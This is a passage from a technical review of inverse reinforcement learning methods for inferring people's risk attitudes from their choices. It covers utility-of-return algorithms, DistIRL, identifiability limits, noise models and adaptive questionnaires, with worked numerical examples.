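where H is the number of steps. To find that policy, the observer adds the total earned so far, y, to the state. Each action changes (s, y) to (s′, y + r), and the agent receives nothing until the end, when it gets U of the final total. Standard planning methods then work on the enlarged problem. Ignoring y can be costly. In a four-step problem that Lazzati and Metelli constructed, the best policy without it loses 0.5 on a utility scale from 0 to 4.

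The number of possible reward totals can grow exponentially with the number of steps, H, so the method rounds rewards to multiples of a small amount ε₀. If each reward is between 0 and 1, this leaves about H/ε₀ totals for each original state. With four states, five steps and ε₀ = 0.01, the enlarged problem has about 2,000 states at each step.

Using the enlarged state requires knowing the rewards. An observer who also had to learn the rewards could not compute y and would need to track the person's whole history. Lazzati and Metelli therefore assume the rewards are known and infer only U.

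### Testing a utility and finding one

Many utility functions usually fit the same behaviour. Lazzati and Metelli provide one algorithm that tests a proposed utility function and another that finds one that fits. For a candidate utility function U, both use the gap between the highest expected utility the person could have achieved and the expected utility their behaviour achieved. A gap of zero means that U explains the behaviour perfectly.

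CATY-UL, the testing algorithm, goes through each environment in which the observer has watched the person:

1. Estimate the distribution of the person's total return from the demonstrations.
2. Average U over that distribution.
3. Estimate the transition probabilities from samples, and plan the best policy for U in the enlarged problem.
4. Subtract the result of step 2 from the value of the best policy.

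It then adds up the gaps and accepts U if the total is at most a chosen tolerance Δ. Suppose a person takes the sure 10 instead of the example gamble. With a linear utility, the gamble scores 14, so the gap is 4. With U(x) = √(x + 40), ignoring the scaling the method requires, the sure 10 scores 7.07 and the gamble 6.97, so the gap is zero.

TRACTOR-UL, the algorithm that finds a utility function, can start from any increasing one. In each round it plans the best policy for the current utility, simulates it, and compares the resulting totals with the person's. It lowers the utility of totals that the simulated agent reaches more often than the person and raises the utility of those that the person reaches more often. It then replaces the adjusted utility with the nearest function that is increasing and no steeper than a limit L. After the last round, it averages the utilities from all rounds.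 If it starts from a linear utility in the example gamble, the first round raises U(10) and lowers U(20) and U(−40), which makes the curve more concave.

Lazzati and Metelli prove how much data is enough to keep the error at or below ε, given N environments, S states and A actions. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors.

| Task | Demonstrations per environment | Transition samples per environment |
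|---|---|---|
| Test one utility | N²H²/ε² | N²SAH⁴/ε² |
| Test many utilities, or find one | N⁴H⁴L²/ε⁴ | N²S²AH⁵/ε² |

TRACTOR-UL also needs a number of rounds proportional to N⁴H⁴L²/ε⁴. For one environment with five steps, L = 10 and ε = 0.1, the expression for the number of demonstrations equals 2,500 for testing one utility and 625 million for finding one. No person could supply 625 million demonstrations, but these are worst-case guarantees, and the algorithm may need far fewer in practice.

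### What fifteen people said they would do

Lazzati and Metelli avoided this problem by asking people for their plans instead of recording repeated demonstrations. The participants were 15 members of a research laboratory who understood this kind of decision problem and knew all its probabilities. They started at the medium level of a four-level ladder and had five moves.

| Action | Low | Medium | High | Top | Effect on level |
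|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | €0 | €30 | €100 | €500 | none |
| Climb | €0 | €0 | €0 | €0 | 1/3 chance of moving up |
| Cash in | €0 | €60 | €200 | €1,000 | 1/5 chance of moving down |

Each participant stated what they would do in 33 situations, which differed in level, moves left and money earned so far. Ten of the 15 participants gave answers that depended on the money already earned.

No model based only on the current level and the time left can explain such answers, except as noise. Some of them may have been noise. If one odd answer was enough to put a person in this group, random slips on about 4 per cent of answers would put roughly ten out of 15 people in it. Asking about the same level with different earnings may have suggested to participants that earnings should matter. The count also doesn't show that a fixed utility function explains the dependence, since a person could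 have been aiming for a target.

A further test compared how well four utility functions explained the answers. One was measured separately for each participant using the standard gamble, which gives the utility of a sure amount directly. Participants had said what probability of winning €5,000, with nothing otherwise, would be as good as a given sure amount between €10 and €2,000. The table shows the average gap as a percentage of the best achievable utility, so lower is better.

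| Utility function | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Square root (risk-averse) | 13% |
| Personal, from the standard gamble | 22% |
| Linear (risk-neutral) | 28% |
| Square (risk-seeking) | 45% |

Lazzati and Metelli read this as evidence against risk neutrality, but the percentage gap is biased towards concave functions whatever a person's attitude to risk. Suppose someone always ends up with 72 per cent of the best amount just because they plan badly. Their gap is 28 per cent under the linear function, 15 per cent under the square root and 48 per cent under the square, which is close to the pattern in the table.

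The square root fitted 12 of the 15 participants better than their personal utilities did, even though it was the same for everyone. Lazzati and Metelli suggest that people can't apply their attitude towards single gambles to a series of decisions, and that the square root may happen to suit this ladder. For participant 10, however, the gap was 2 per cent with the personal function and 25 per cent with the square root. Two other participants were within about 1 per cent of the best under all four functions, so their answers give almost no information about their attitude to risk.

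The researchers also ran TRACTOR-UL on participant 10's answers. It found utility functions that fit the answers, but the result depended on the starting function. In simulations with up to 1,000 states, larger problems took longer per round but did not need more rounds. Adding environments increased the number of rounds needed.

### Inferring how variable the rewards are

The methods described so far require the rewards to be known in advance. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2026) presents DistIRL, a method for learning the rewards, including their spread. DistIRL gives each action in each state a probability distribution over rewards, such as a normal distribution with its own mean and variance, whereas most inverse methods give it a single reward.

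To learn these distributions, it compares the whole range of returns instead of the averages. One return distribution dominates another if, for every threshold, it has no greater chance of falling at or below that threshold. Everyone who prefers more reward to less then prefers it, whatever their attitude to risk. DistIRL looks for rewards under which the demonstrator's returns come as close as possible to dominating those of the program's own policy. It measures the shortfall as

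∫₀¹ max(F_π⁻¹(u) − F_E⁻¹(u), 0) du

where F_π⁻¹ and F_E⁻¹ are the quantiles of the program's and the demonstrator's returns. Suppose the demonstrator earns a sure 14 and the program takes the example gamble. Both average 14, so a method that compares averages finds no difference. But the gamble pays 6 more in 90 per cent of cases, so the shortfall is 5.4.

DistIRL accounts for risk by choosing a policy that maximises a distortion risk measure, such as CVaR. The designer picks this measure beforehand, and the main experiments use CVaR at 0.05. DistIRL therefore infers rewards for an assumed attitude to risk, and Wu and colleagues leave learning the risk measure to future work. They report that the exact measure matters little as long as it is not too far from the demonstrator's real attitude, but an observer may not know that attitude.

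Training alternates between estimating the return distribution of the current policy, improving the policy's risk-adjusted value, and changing the rewards to reduce the shortfall. A penalty keeps the rewards close to a prior distribution. The convergence proofs use a nested risk measure, but the practical algorithm learns a full return distribution and applies CVaR to it in each state, which is closer to the fixed scheme.

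In a small grid experiment, a simulated cautious agent could go to a goal with a reliable reward or to one whose reward had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. It chose the reliable goal in nine of ten demonstrations. DistIRL identified both goals as valuable and found the high variance at the second, which a Bayesian method that uses only average returns missed. However, the demonstrations alone can't establish that variance, because at α = 0.05 the uncertain reward is worth about −1.06 to the agent, and a certain reward of −1.06 would make the goal equally unattractive. Distinguishing these explanations must therefore depend partly on DistIRL's prior and other assumptions, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't recover a unique true reward.

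The only data from living subjects come from mice. Wu and colleagues used 159 sequences of spontaneous behaviour, such as grooming and sniffing, along with recordings of dopamine, a brain chemical linked to reward. They gave DistIRL only the behaviour. The average rewards it inferred correlated with average dopamine levels at about 0.3, which accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation. DistIRL's reward distributions also matched the dopamine distributions better than the Bayesian method's did. Part of the match in shape may come from Wu and colleagues' choice of a skewed reward distribution, which they based on earlier findings about dopamine.

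They also tested DistIRL on simulated robots with rare, large penalties. The cheetah, for example, lost 70 points with probability 0.1 whenever it ran too fast. Each method learned from ten demonstrations by an expert trained to maximise CVaR. The table gives average scores over five training runs.

| Method | Cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistIRL | 3,469 | 886 | 1,526 |
| Copying the expert's actions | 2,828 | 346 | 1,321 |
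| ValueDICE (assumes risk neutrality) | 1,259 | 260 | 798 |
| Expert | 3,540 | 892 | 1,478 |

DistIRL came close to the expert on all three robots. In a separate cheetah test, its score fell from 1 to 0.22 when it compared only average returns, on a scale where the worst variant scored 0 and the best scored 1. But DistIRL had an advantage in the main comparison because it assumed the same kind of caution that the expert had. The results show that the method works when the designer's assumption about caution is right, which is easier to arrange with a simulated expert than with a person.

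### What each approach needs and can represent

| | Distorted surprises | Utility of the total return | DistIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer must know | Rewards and probabilities | Rewards, and how to sample transitions | The risk measure and a suitable prior |
| Method infers | Weights and curvature for good and bad surprises | An increasing utility function | A distribution for each reward |
| Can past earnings change the choice? | No | Yes | No |
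| Human evidence | Investment task with brain scans | Stated plans of 15 laboratory members | None |

The investment task is the strongest human evidence here, but it supports the model of Shen and colleagues and does not test Ratliff and Mazumdar's gradient method. None of the approaches learns both the rewards and the attitude to risk without fixing one of them first. The observer can reasonably treat the rewards as known for an investment assistant, because they are amounts of money. But there is no agreed way to weigh comfort, time and danger against each other for a driver, and an error in those weights would distort the inferred attitude to risk.

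The choice of approach also affects what the observer concludes from the same behaviour. Suppose someone reaches the wallet decision equally often with €0 and with €1,000 already earned. They always take the sure €50 when they have €0, and the even chance of €150 when they have €1,000. An observer who tracks earnings can explain every choice with a square-root utility. An observer who records only the current state sees the person take each option half the time and concludes that they are indifferent, which corresponds to κ = 1/3 in the simple rule for surprises. This observer then predicts a 50% chance of each option whatever the person has earned, although the choice is completely predictable from earnings.

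## Why can different risk attitudes explain the same behaviour?

An observer can record everything a person does and still not know why they did it. In the earlier choice between a sure 10 and a gamble that pays 20 with probability 0.9 and −40 with probability 0.1, someone who takes the sure 10 may be cautious about the worst outcomes, weigh losses more heavily than gains, or misjudge the odds. The table shows when each explanation fits the choice, and the setting at which the gamble is worth exactly 8.

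| Explanation | Value of the gamble | Fits the choice if | Worth 8 at |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR with correct odds | 20 − 6/α | α < 0.6 | α = 0.5 |
| Entropic risk with correct odds | −(1/β) ln(0.9e^(−20β) + 0.1e^(40β)) | β > 0.018 | β = 0.025 |
| Losses count λ times | 18 − 4λ | λ > 2 | λ = 2.5 |
| Risk-neutral, believes the loss has probability q | 20 − 60q | q > 1/6 | q = 0.2 |

The explanations can also combine. Someone who believes the loss has probability q, counts losses λ times and applies CVaR at α values the gamble at 20 − (q/α)(20 + 40λ). They take the sure 10 whenever

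q(2 + 4λ) > α

A single choice gives one inequality with three unknowns. The values q = 0.12, λ = 1.2 and α = 0.8 together satisfy it, although none of these small departures from neutrality would be enough alone.

Asking about other odds may not help. For any stated probability of loss p up to 0.5, a person with α = 0.5, a person with λ = 2.5 and a risk-neutral person who thinks losses are twice as likely as stated all value the gamble at 20 − 120p. No number of such questions would tell these three apart. The entropic person gives slightly different answers, valuing the gamble at 13.5 rather than 14 when p = 0.05.

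A machine that acts for these people may still need to treat them differently. If it knows that the loss really has probability 0.1, it should take the sure 10 for the person with α = 0.5 and the gamble for the risk-neutral person with mistaken odds. The risk-neutral person would value the gamble at 14 if they knew the true probability. The same problem arises with Participant 2 in Singh and colleagues' driving study, who kept far behind the leading car.

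### Choices give limits, and some give nothing

A choice shows which option a person prefers but not by how much. Lazzati and Metelli give an example with two options. Option A returns a total of 1, 1.5 or 2 with probabilities 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, and option B returns 1 with probability 0.2 and 1.5 with probability 0.8. If we set the scale with U(0) = 0 and U(2) = 2, a person who picks A reveals only that

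U(1.5) ≤ ⅔ × (1 + U(1))

This excludes every linear or concave utility function, so the person isn't risk-neutral or risk-averse throughout. But a third of the possible pairs of values for U(1) and U(1.5) remain. One has U(1) = 0.1 and U(1.5) = 0.5, and another has U(1) = 1.5 and U(1.5) = 1.6. An even chance of 0 or 2 has an expected utility of 1. If the person chose between that gamble and a sure 1, they would gamble under the first pair and take the sure 1 under the second.

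Some behaviour doesn't even narrow down the possible risk attitudes. Lazzati and Metelli prove that if the result of every action is certain, everyone with a strictly increasing utility function chooses the actions with the highest total reward. CVaR and entropic risk lead to the same choice, because both value a sure amount at that amount. The last row of Holt and Laury's list, where both payments are certain, can therefore show that someone was careless, but not whether they are cautious about risk.

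A choice with uncertain outcomes can also be uninformative about a person's risk attitude. If one option is at least as good as the other at every quantile, a person will accept it whatever their α. Someone watching Rojas and Lee's pendulum task could not have told the cautious agent from the neutral one. A long record of a person's driving may contain only a few moments that give evidence of their attitude to risk.

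### Caution can hide in the reward

So far, the observer has known the payoffs. An observer who doesn't know them can explain a person's caution by assuming a larger loss. Someone who counts a loss of 40 as 100 because of loss aversion behaves exactly like someone without loss aversion who really would lose 100. More generally, in a single decision, a risk-neutral person whose reward for an amount x is √x makes the same choices as someone whose reward is x and whose utility is the square root of that reward. Their choices can differ over several steps, because the square roots of separate payments don't add up to the square root of the total.

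The reward is ambiguous even when the observer knows that the person is risk-neutral. Without further assumptions, a constant reward explains any behaviour, since it makes all actions equally good. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, rule this out by studying agents that receive a bonus for varying their actions. Such an agent takes every action sometimes and better actions more often, so the observer can learn about the reward from how often it takes each one.

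Some ambiguity remains, and a simple count shows how much. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The observed probabilities supply only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because they add up to 1 in each state. That leaves one free number per state, so with 50 states and four actions, behaviour fixes 150 of the 200 numbers. Cao and colleagues prove that for any function v of the state, the reward

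f(s, a) = τ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

produces the observed policy π, where τ is the weight on the bonus and the expectation is over the next state s′. Here v(s) is how much the agent values being in state s, and the observer can choose it freely. The observer therefore can't tell whether a person takes a road because they enjoy it or because they like where it leads.

Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, use a least-squares rule to choose one reward from this set. They describe it as a representative of the compatible rewards, so the fact that the rule selects only one is not evidence that it is the person's actual reward.

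For a risk-neutral agent in an unchanged environment, it doesn't matter which of these rewards a designer uses, but it can matter a great deal if the designer adds caution afterwards. Suppose the example gamble leads to either a "win" state with a reward of 20 or a "loss" state with a reward of −40. Ignoring discounting, the formula also allows a reward of 14 for choosing the gamble and none in either state. An agent with α = 0.5 values the gamble at 8 under the original reward but at 14 under the alternative, which replaces the two outcomes with their average. A designer who infers a reward by assuming neutrality and then sets α to 0.5 may therefore get an agent that takes the gamble over the sure 10.

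### Noise can look like an attitude

People also choose inconsistently, so the person who took the sure 10 may have made a mistake. Such mistakes don't always cancel out. On Holt and Laury's list of ten choices, a risk-neutral person makes four safe choices, but someone who answers at random makes five on average, which counts as mildly risk-averse. If the list were designed so that a risk-neutral person made seven safe choices, the same random answers would look risk-seeking.

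Researchers usually allow for noise by assuming that people are more likely to pick an option the further its expected utility exceeds that of the alternative. Apesteguia and Ballester show in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* that, in standard models of this kind, a more risk-averse person can be less likely to pick the safe option. They argue that such models may fail to identify a person's attitude to risk and may produce biased estimates.

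An example shows how this can happen. Suppose a person who already has 50 faces the usual choice, so they end up with 60 for certain or with 70 or 10. Their utility has the same form as for Holt and Laury's list, x^(1−r)/(1−r), or ln x when r = 1. They take the sure amount with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−d/0.02))

where d is its advantage in expected utility.

| Risk aversion r | Chance of taking the sure amount | What the gamble is really worth to them |
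|---|---|---|
| 0.745 | 58% | 9.9 |
| 1 | 88% | 7.6 |
| 2 | 58% | −6.3 |

Raising r eventually shrinks every difference in utility, so a very cautious person looks almost indifferent in the model. If someone takes the sure amount 58 per cent of the time, r = 0.745 and r = 2 both fit. A person with r = 0.745 would give up the gamble for any sure amount above 9.9, while a person with r = 2 would pay 6 to avoid it.

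### Mistake or preference?

People make systematic mistakes as well as random ones. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can learn about someone whose rationality is unknown. They describe a person by a reward and a "planner", which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. They show that any reward is compatible with any behaviour, because some planner can produce that behaviour whatever the reward is.

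Applied to the person who takes the sure 10, their argument allows three odd explanations:

- The person wants nothing and takes the sure option automatically.
- The person values the act of taking the sure option and plans perfectly.
- The person hates taking the sure option and always does what they like least.

All three fit perfectly, and watching the person in more environments would not rule them out. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues to a machine that acts without knowing the true reward. Whatever the machine does, its shortfall under some possible reward is at least half the largest that any policy could have under any reward.

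Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't settle which one is right. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner. Any such program must contain enough information to generate the behaviour, and adding a few lines to a description of the behaviour produces any of the three odd explanations. These are therefore almost as short as an explanation can be. Reversing both the reward and the planner also takes very little code, so simplicity can't distinguish a person's goals from their opposites.

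This part of the argument is a proof, provided that the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. The claim that sensible explanations are longer is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support by pointing out how much detail a realistic account of human bias needs. For example, irrelevant numbers can influence what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

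In practice, no researcher considers every possible planner. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people routinely judge each other's goals and mistakes, and often agree, so they must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. A machine needs them too. Risk attitudes are a difficult case because people disagree about which of them are mistakes. In a 1974 study, Slovic and Tversky asked participants about the Allais paradox, a pair of choices in which many people violate expected utility theory. Participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

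The disagreement affects what a machine should do. A machine acting for someone who follows prospect theory with Tversky and Kahneman's parameter estimates could copy all of that person's attitudes or correct some of them.

| What the machine treats as a mistake | Gamble is worth a sure | Against a sure 5 | Against a sure 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | sure 5 | sure 10 |
| Misweighted probabilities | 8.8 | gamble | sure 10 |
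| Misweighted probabilities and loss aversion | 13.7 | gamble | gamble |

These three machines predict exactly the same behaviour from the person, so observing more of it could not show which one serves the person best.

### What a utility that fits may get wrong

Even if the observer knows the rewards and the odds, and assumes that the person maximises expected utility without mistakes, many utility functions may fit the person's behaviour. An algorithm that returns one of them may return the wrong one. Lazzati and Metelli prove four results about the problems this can cause, each using a small example in which two utility functions explain the same behaviour.

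Utilities that fit the same choice can make opposite predictions when the odds change. In one example, a person prefers equal chances of 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1 to equal chances of 0.25 and 0.75. Two utilities fit this choice and differ only in whether they value 0.75 at 0.02 or 0.99. The alternative is then replaced with a 30 per cent chance of 1 and otherwise nothing. With the low value for 0.75, the person switches to the new alternative, which scores 0.597 against 0.505, but with the high value they keep their original choice, which scores 0.748 against 0.597.

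A change in rewards can have the same effect, even when the utilities are close. In another example, two utilities agree at every total that can occur except 1, where the first utility is 0.9 and the second is 0.8. After the rewards change, one option has an expected utility of 0.8 under both utilities, while the other has 0.81 under the first and 0.72 under the second. The predicted choice therefore depends on a small difference that the original behaviour did not reveal.

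Imitation can fail even when the environment stays the same. Suppose a person takes a sure 0.5 instead of a 9 per cent chance of 1. One utility that fits this choice values the two options equally, so a machine that maximises it may take the gamble. Under another utility that fits, the sure 0.5 is worth 1.099 and the gamble 0.099. Measured by this second utility, a machine that maximises the first can lose a full unit, on a scale from 0 to 2, while appearing to imitate the person perfectly. Lazzati and Metelli point out that if a machine only needs to imitate, it can avoid this problem by copying the person's actions directly.

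The observer may also want to judge how much the person would value some other behaviour. If a person can choose between sure totals of 0, 1 and 2 and takes the 2, that choice is consistent with a utility U(1) of either 0.1 or 1.1. A policy that earns 1 would be nearly worthless to the person if U(1) is 0.1, but more than half as good as the best policy if U(1) is 1.1.

These results show that observing a person in one environment can reveal too little about their risk attitude, but not that it always does. Lazzati and Metelli chose the utilities in each example to disagree, and two utilities drawn at random from the feasible set might often recommend the same action. Lazzati and Metelli also prove that observing the same person in enough different environments can remove the ambiguity.

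### When the model of behaviour is wrong

More data can make matters worse if the observer doesn't consider the true explanation. Suppose an observer assumes that a person with α = 0.5 is risk-neutral and estimates how bad the loss feels to them. The estimate settles at 100 instead of 40, and the observer becomes very confident in it because it perfectly predicts the person's choices for every probability of loss up to 0.5. But if the prize rises from 20 to 100, with a 10 per cent chance of loss, the gamble is worth 80 under the observer's model and only 72 to the person. A machine that relies on the model would refuse a sure 75 that the person would have taken.

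Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Milli and colleagues on how a wrong model of a person's reward can lead to disastrous decisions made with high confidence. The common assumption that people choose well apart from random noise is risky for the same reason. If someone repeatedly makes the same mistake, an observer who assumes this will conclude that they wanted the result.

It isn't obvious how to measure a model's error. Cheng and colleagues, whose method selects from a finite list of candidate attitudes, define the error as the gap between the person's true valuation of a risk and the closest candidate valuation. They believe that a well-constructed list can keep this error small even if it omits the true attitude. However, the candidate with the closest valuation can still predict the wrong choice. Suppose the person has α = 0.5 and the list contains 0.25, 0.75 and 1. The person values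 the example gamble at 8, so they prefer the sure 10. Under the three candidates, the gamble is worth −4, 12 and 14. The closest candidate, α = 0.75, wrongly predicts that the person will gamble, while α = 0.25 predicts the right choice even though its valuation is three times as far off.

### When the ambiguity is harmless

An observer doesn't need to know why a person took the sure 10 if the same action is best next time under every remaining explanation. A person who knows the true odds and prefers a sure 10 to the gamble also prefers a sure 12, whether the reason is α, β or λ. They would also still prefer the sure 10 if the gamble got worse. But if the sure amount falls to 9, the best action depends on the explanation, because a person with α between about 0.55 and 0.6 would now gamble.

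A machine can check whether this ambiguity affects its decision by computing the best action under each explanation in the feasible set, or under a representative sample if the set is large. If the same action is best under all of them, the machine can take it. If not, it can at least calculate how much worse the wrong choice would be under each one.

The check depends on which explanations the machine considers. If the machine allows that the person may have had the odds wrong, it can no longer be sure that taking the 12 is right, because a risk-neutral person who knew the true odds would value the gamble at 14. Above 14, the sure amount is the better choice under all four explanations in the first table. Between 10 and 14, the machine has to know whether the person was cautious or misinformed.

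## Which questions or environments would tell risk attitudes apart?

To tell whether a person was cautious or misinformed, a machine needs a question that the two kinds of people would answer differently. Small changes to the choice between a sure 10 and the gamble on 20 or −40 can produce such a question. Suppose four people all value that gamble at about 8 and refuse it. One applies CVaR at α = 0.5, one applies entropic risk at β = 0.025, one weights losses 2.5 times as heavily as gains, and one is risk-neutral but believes the loss has a probability of 0.2.

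### Three small changes to one gamble

Dividing every payoff by 10 gives a choice between a sure 1 and a gamble on 2 or −4. The CVaR threshold stays at α = 0.6, but the entropic threshold moves from β = 0.018 to about 0.18. The entropic person now accepts the gamble, and the other three still refuse.

Adding 40 to every payoff makes the choice one between a sure 50 and a gamble that pays 60 or 0. If the person measures losses from zero, no outcome is a loss, so loss aversion has no effect. CVaR and entropic risk rank the options as before, because both rise by 40 for each option.

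The third change makes the unlikely event favourable. The person can take a sure 3 or a bet that pays 20 if the 10 per cent event happens and nothing otherwise. Someone who overestimates the event's probability finds this bet attractive, but a cautious person who knows the odds does not.

| Person | Payoffs divided by 10, against a sure 1 | 40 added to payoffs, against a sure 50 | Bet on the 10% event, against a sure 3 |
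|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR, α = 0.5 | 0.8, refuses | 48, refuses | 0, refuses |
| Entropic, β = 0.025 | 1.4, accepts | 48, refuses | 1.6, refuses |
| Losses count 2.5 times | 0.8, refuses | 54, accepts | 2, refuses |
| Neutral, believes 0.2 | 0.8, refuses | 48, refuses | 4, accepts |

Each person gives a different set of three answers, but the second question works only if the reference point stays at zero. A person who starts to think of the sure 50 as already theirs sees the gamble as a chance to gain 10 or lose 50, and refuses it if losses count more than 1.8 times as much as gains. The experimenter should therefore state the prizes as 60 and 0. Handing over 40 first and then offering the original gamble would probably bring back the feeling of loss.

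The experimenter can also misread the answers if several causes combine. Someone who believes the loss has a probability of 0.12, weights losses by 1.2 and applies CVaR at α = 0.8 gives the same three answers as the purely loss-averse person. Raising the sure 50 to 52 would separate them, because the gamble on 60 or 0 is worth 54 to the loss-averse person and only 51 to the other.

Distinguishing between kinds of caution requires a separate test. A person whose choices follow a Wang distortion with a shift of 0.44 values the original gamble at 8, as the CVaR person does. If the probability of loss rises to 0.3, the gamble is worth −16 to the CVaR person and −8 to the Wang person, so only the CVaR person would pay 12 to avoid it.

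### Measuring beliefs directly

A simpler test for mistaken beliefs is to correct them. If the neutral person in the table becomes convinced that the loss has a probability of 0.1, they switch to the original gamble, while the other three still take the sure 10. This test can't be used on a driver, because nobody can tell them the exact probability that the car in front will brake.

The observer can instead compare the uncertain event with a known chance. Suppose a person is indifferent between losing 40 if the leader brakes and losing 40 if a red ball is drawn from an urn of 100 balls, 20 of them red. If only the probabilities matter to them, they treat braking as 20 per cent likely, whatever their attitude to risk. *Eliciting reference measures of law-invariant functionals* (Liebrich and Wang, 2025) studies the general problem of recovering the probabilities someone uses from the values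 they assign to uncertain prospects.

The comparison should use a loss, because a person with α = 0.5 places no value on a prize they have less than an even chance of winning, and so would have no preference between bets on such prizes. The comparison also fails for people who distrust unknown odds, as most people do in the Ellsberg paradox. They might choose the urn even if they thought braking was slightly less likely than drawing a red ball.

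### What behaviour in every environment would reveal

Lazzati and Metelli prove that an observer could, in principle, uniquely identify the utility function of a person who maximises expected utility, once the utilities of the lowest and highest total rewards are fixed to set the scale. They assume that the problems have at least three states, two actions and two steps, and that the observer knows all the deterministic policies that are optimal for the person under every possible set of rewards and transition probabilities.

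The standard gamble, which their own study also used, shows why this is plausible. Suppose U(0) = 0 and U(2) = 2, and a person chooses between a sure 1 and a gamble that gives 2 with probability p and 0 otherwise. If they switch to the gamble at p = 0.55, then U(1) = 1.1, and if they switch at p = 0.05, then U(1) = 0.1. Each answer can halve the range that contains the switching point, so ten answers locate it to within about 0.001. Measuring the curve at 100 totals with that precision would take 1,000 error-free answers.

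The proposition requires an infinite number of environments, and the observer must know every policy the person considers equally good, although people normally show only one. Lazzati and Metelli's study of 15 people used a single environment. In their simulations with several environments, the algorithm sometimes worked best with much smaller steps, which they attribute to there being fewer utilities that fit.

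The result also assumes that the person maximises expected utility. Someone with α = 0.5 who answered the questions above would switch at p = 0.75 for a sure 1 and at p = 0.8 for a sure 1.2, which the observer would record as utilities of 1.5 and 1.6. An even chance of 1 or 2 would have an expected utility of 1.75, so the observer would expect the person to prefer it to a sure 1.2. The person would instead take the sure 1.2, because they value the gamble by its worst half, which pays 1.

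### Testing a list of candidates

To make the problem manageable, Cheng and colleagues consider only a finite list of candidates, each combining a cost function with a risk measure. They prove that any two candidates imply different answers to at least one choice between two options, provided there are at least three possible outcomes and some technical conditions hold.

The third outcome is essential. If the only possible results are 20 and −40, nobody has a reason to prefer the option with the higher chance of −40, so we can't infer how cautious people are from their answers.

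Even with three outcomes, many questions fail to tell risk attitudes apart. Suppose one option loses 50 with probability p, the other loses 100 with probability q, and the candidate risk levels are α = 0.25 and α = 0.5. With p = 0.2 and q = 0.15, both candidates choose the smaller loss. Whenever p and q are both below 0.25, both candidates make the same choice as a risk-neutral person. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.2, the two options count as losses of 50 and 80 at α = 0.25 but 50 and 40 at α = 0.5, so the candidates choose differently.

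After each answer, the method calculates every candidate's regret, which is how much worse the chosen option is than the best one by that candidate's own measure. It then gives each candidate a weight proportional to

exp(−k × total regret so far)

where k controls how quickly the weights change. The table shows the effect of one answer, the choice of the sure 10 over the original gamble, on four candidates that start with equal weights. To calculate the weights, we divide the regrets by 60 so that the payoffs span a range of 1, as they do in Cheng and colleagues' analysis.

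| Candidate α | Value of the gamble | Regret | Weight, k = 4 | Weight, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −4 | 0 | 27% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 8 | 0 | 27% | 31% |
| 0.75 | 12 | 2 | 24% | 22% |
| 1 | 14 | 4 | 21% | 16% |

This method never rules out a candidate completely, so one careless answer does less harm than in the envelope method. With a larger k, it needs fewer questions to reach a conclusion but is more likely to settle on the wrong candidate.

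The method chooses the question that maximizes the product of the two leading candidates' regrets. A candidate's regret is the value lost, by its own valuation, if the other candidate's choice is taken. Here the leaders are α = 0.25 and α = 0.5, which value the gamble at −4 and 8. If the observer offers a sure amount x between those values, the product is (x + 4)(8 − x), which is largest at x = 2. The next question is therefore the gamble against a sure 2, where both regrets are 6. An alternative rule takes a weighted average of the product over many pairs of candidates, using the candidates' weights. This helps early on, when the true candidate may not be among the two leaders.

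In the first version, from 2023, Cheng and colleagues simulated an agent with 36 candidates and a pool of 500 questions. Both rules identified the right candidate far sooner than random questions, which took up to 5,000 rounds. Cheng and colleagues proved only that random questions would eventually succeed, and their evidence for the faster rules came from simulations. They gave as much attention to decisions with no fixed end, where the observer must also infer a discount factor, as to decisions with one.

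The version revised in December 2025 concentrates on adaptive questionnaires with two options per question and treats the case with no fixed end as preliminary. It adds a guarantee for a finite number of questions, N. The guaranteed error shrinks roughly as 1/√N, so asking four times as many questions roughly halves it. In its simulations, fewer than 50 questions were enough. A patient person could answer that many, but people, unlike the simulated agents, can get bored or misread a question.

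Fewer questions can be enough if each one has more options. The first version proves that when the costs are known, a single question can separate any number of candidates. For 20 candidates, however, that question would have 20 options involving 41 possible outcomes, and few people could answer it reliably.

### When the truth is not on the list

In another of the 2023 simulations, the agent's true α was 0.76, but the nearest candidates were 0.74 and 0.78. With the adaptive methods, the estimate was unclear at first but then settled on one of these, while with random questions it never settled. Cheng and colleagues count this in favour of adaptive questions, and an error of 0.02 would rarely matter. But the final weights strongly favoured a wrong candidate, and an observer who saw only those weights could not have known it was wrong.

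A list that contains only the wrong kind of explanation is more dangerous. If every candidate uses CVaR with correct odds, a person who counts losses 2.5 times looks exactly like α = 0.5 in questions about the original gamble. A machine that adopted this level would choose the sure 50 over the gamble on 60 or 0, although the person would take the gamble. A designer can reduce this risk by including several kinds of explanation and by holding back some answers from the fitting to test the winning candidate's predictions. The test should include altered questions, such as those with the added 40, because more questions of the same kind would not expose the error.

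### Allowing for wrong answers

People also give answers that don't match their preferences, because they are tired, unsure of what they want or nearly indifferent. Liu, Liu and Wei (2026) allow for such answers in *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume only that the probability of a person choosing the option they prefer always exceeds some fixed level above one half. Their candidate risk measures include non-coherent ones, such as value at risk.

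Each answer multiplies the odds of a candidate that predicted it over one that didn't by a fixed factor, whatever the size of the regret. A factor of 9 suits a person who answers correctly 90 per cent of the time. The observer usually doesn't know how often the person answers correctly, and too large a factor produces false confidence. Most questions compare the two leading candidates, but a fixed share compare a random pair, so that a few early mistakes can't permanently rule out the true candidate.

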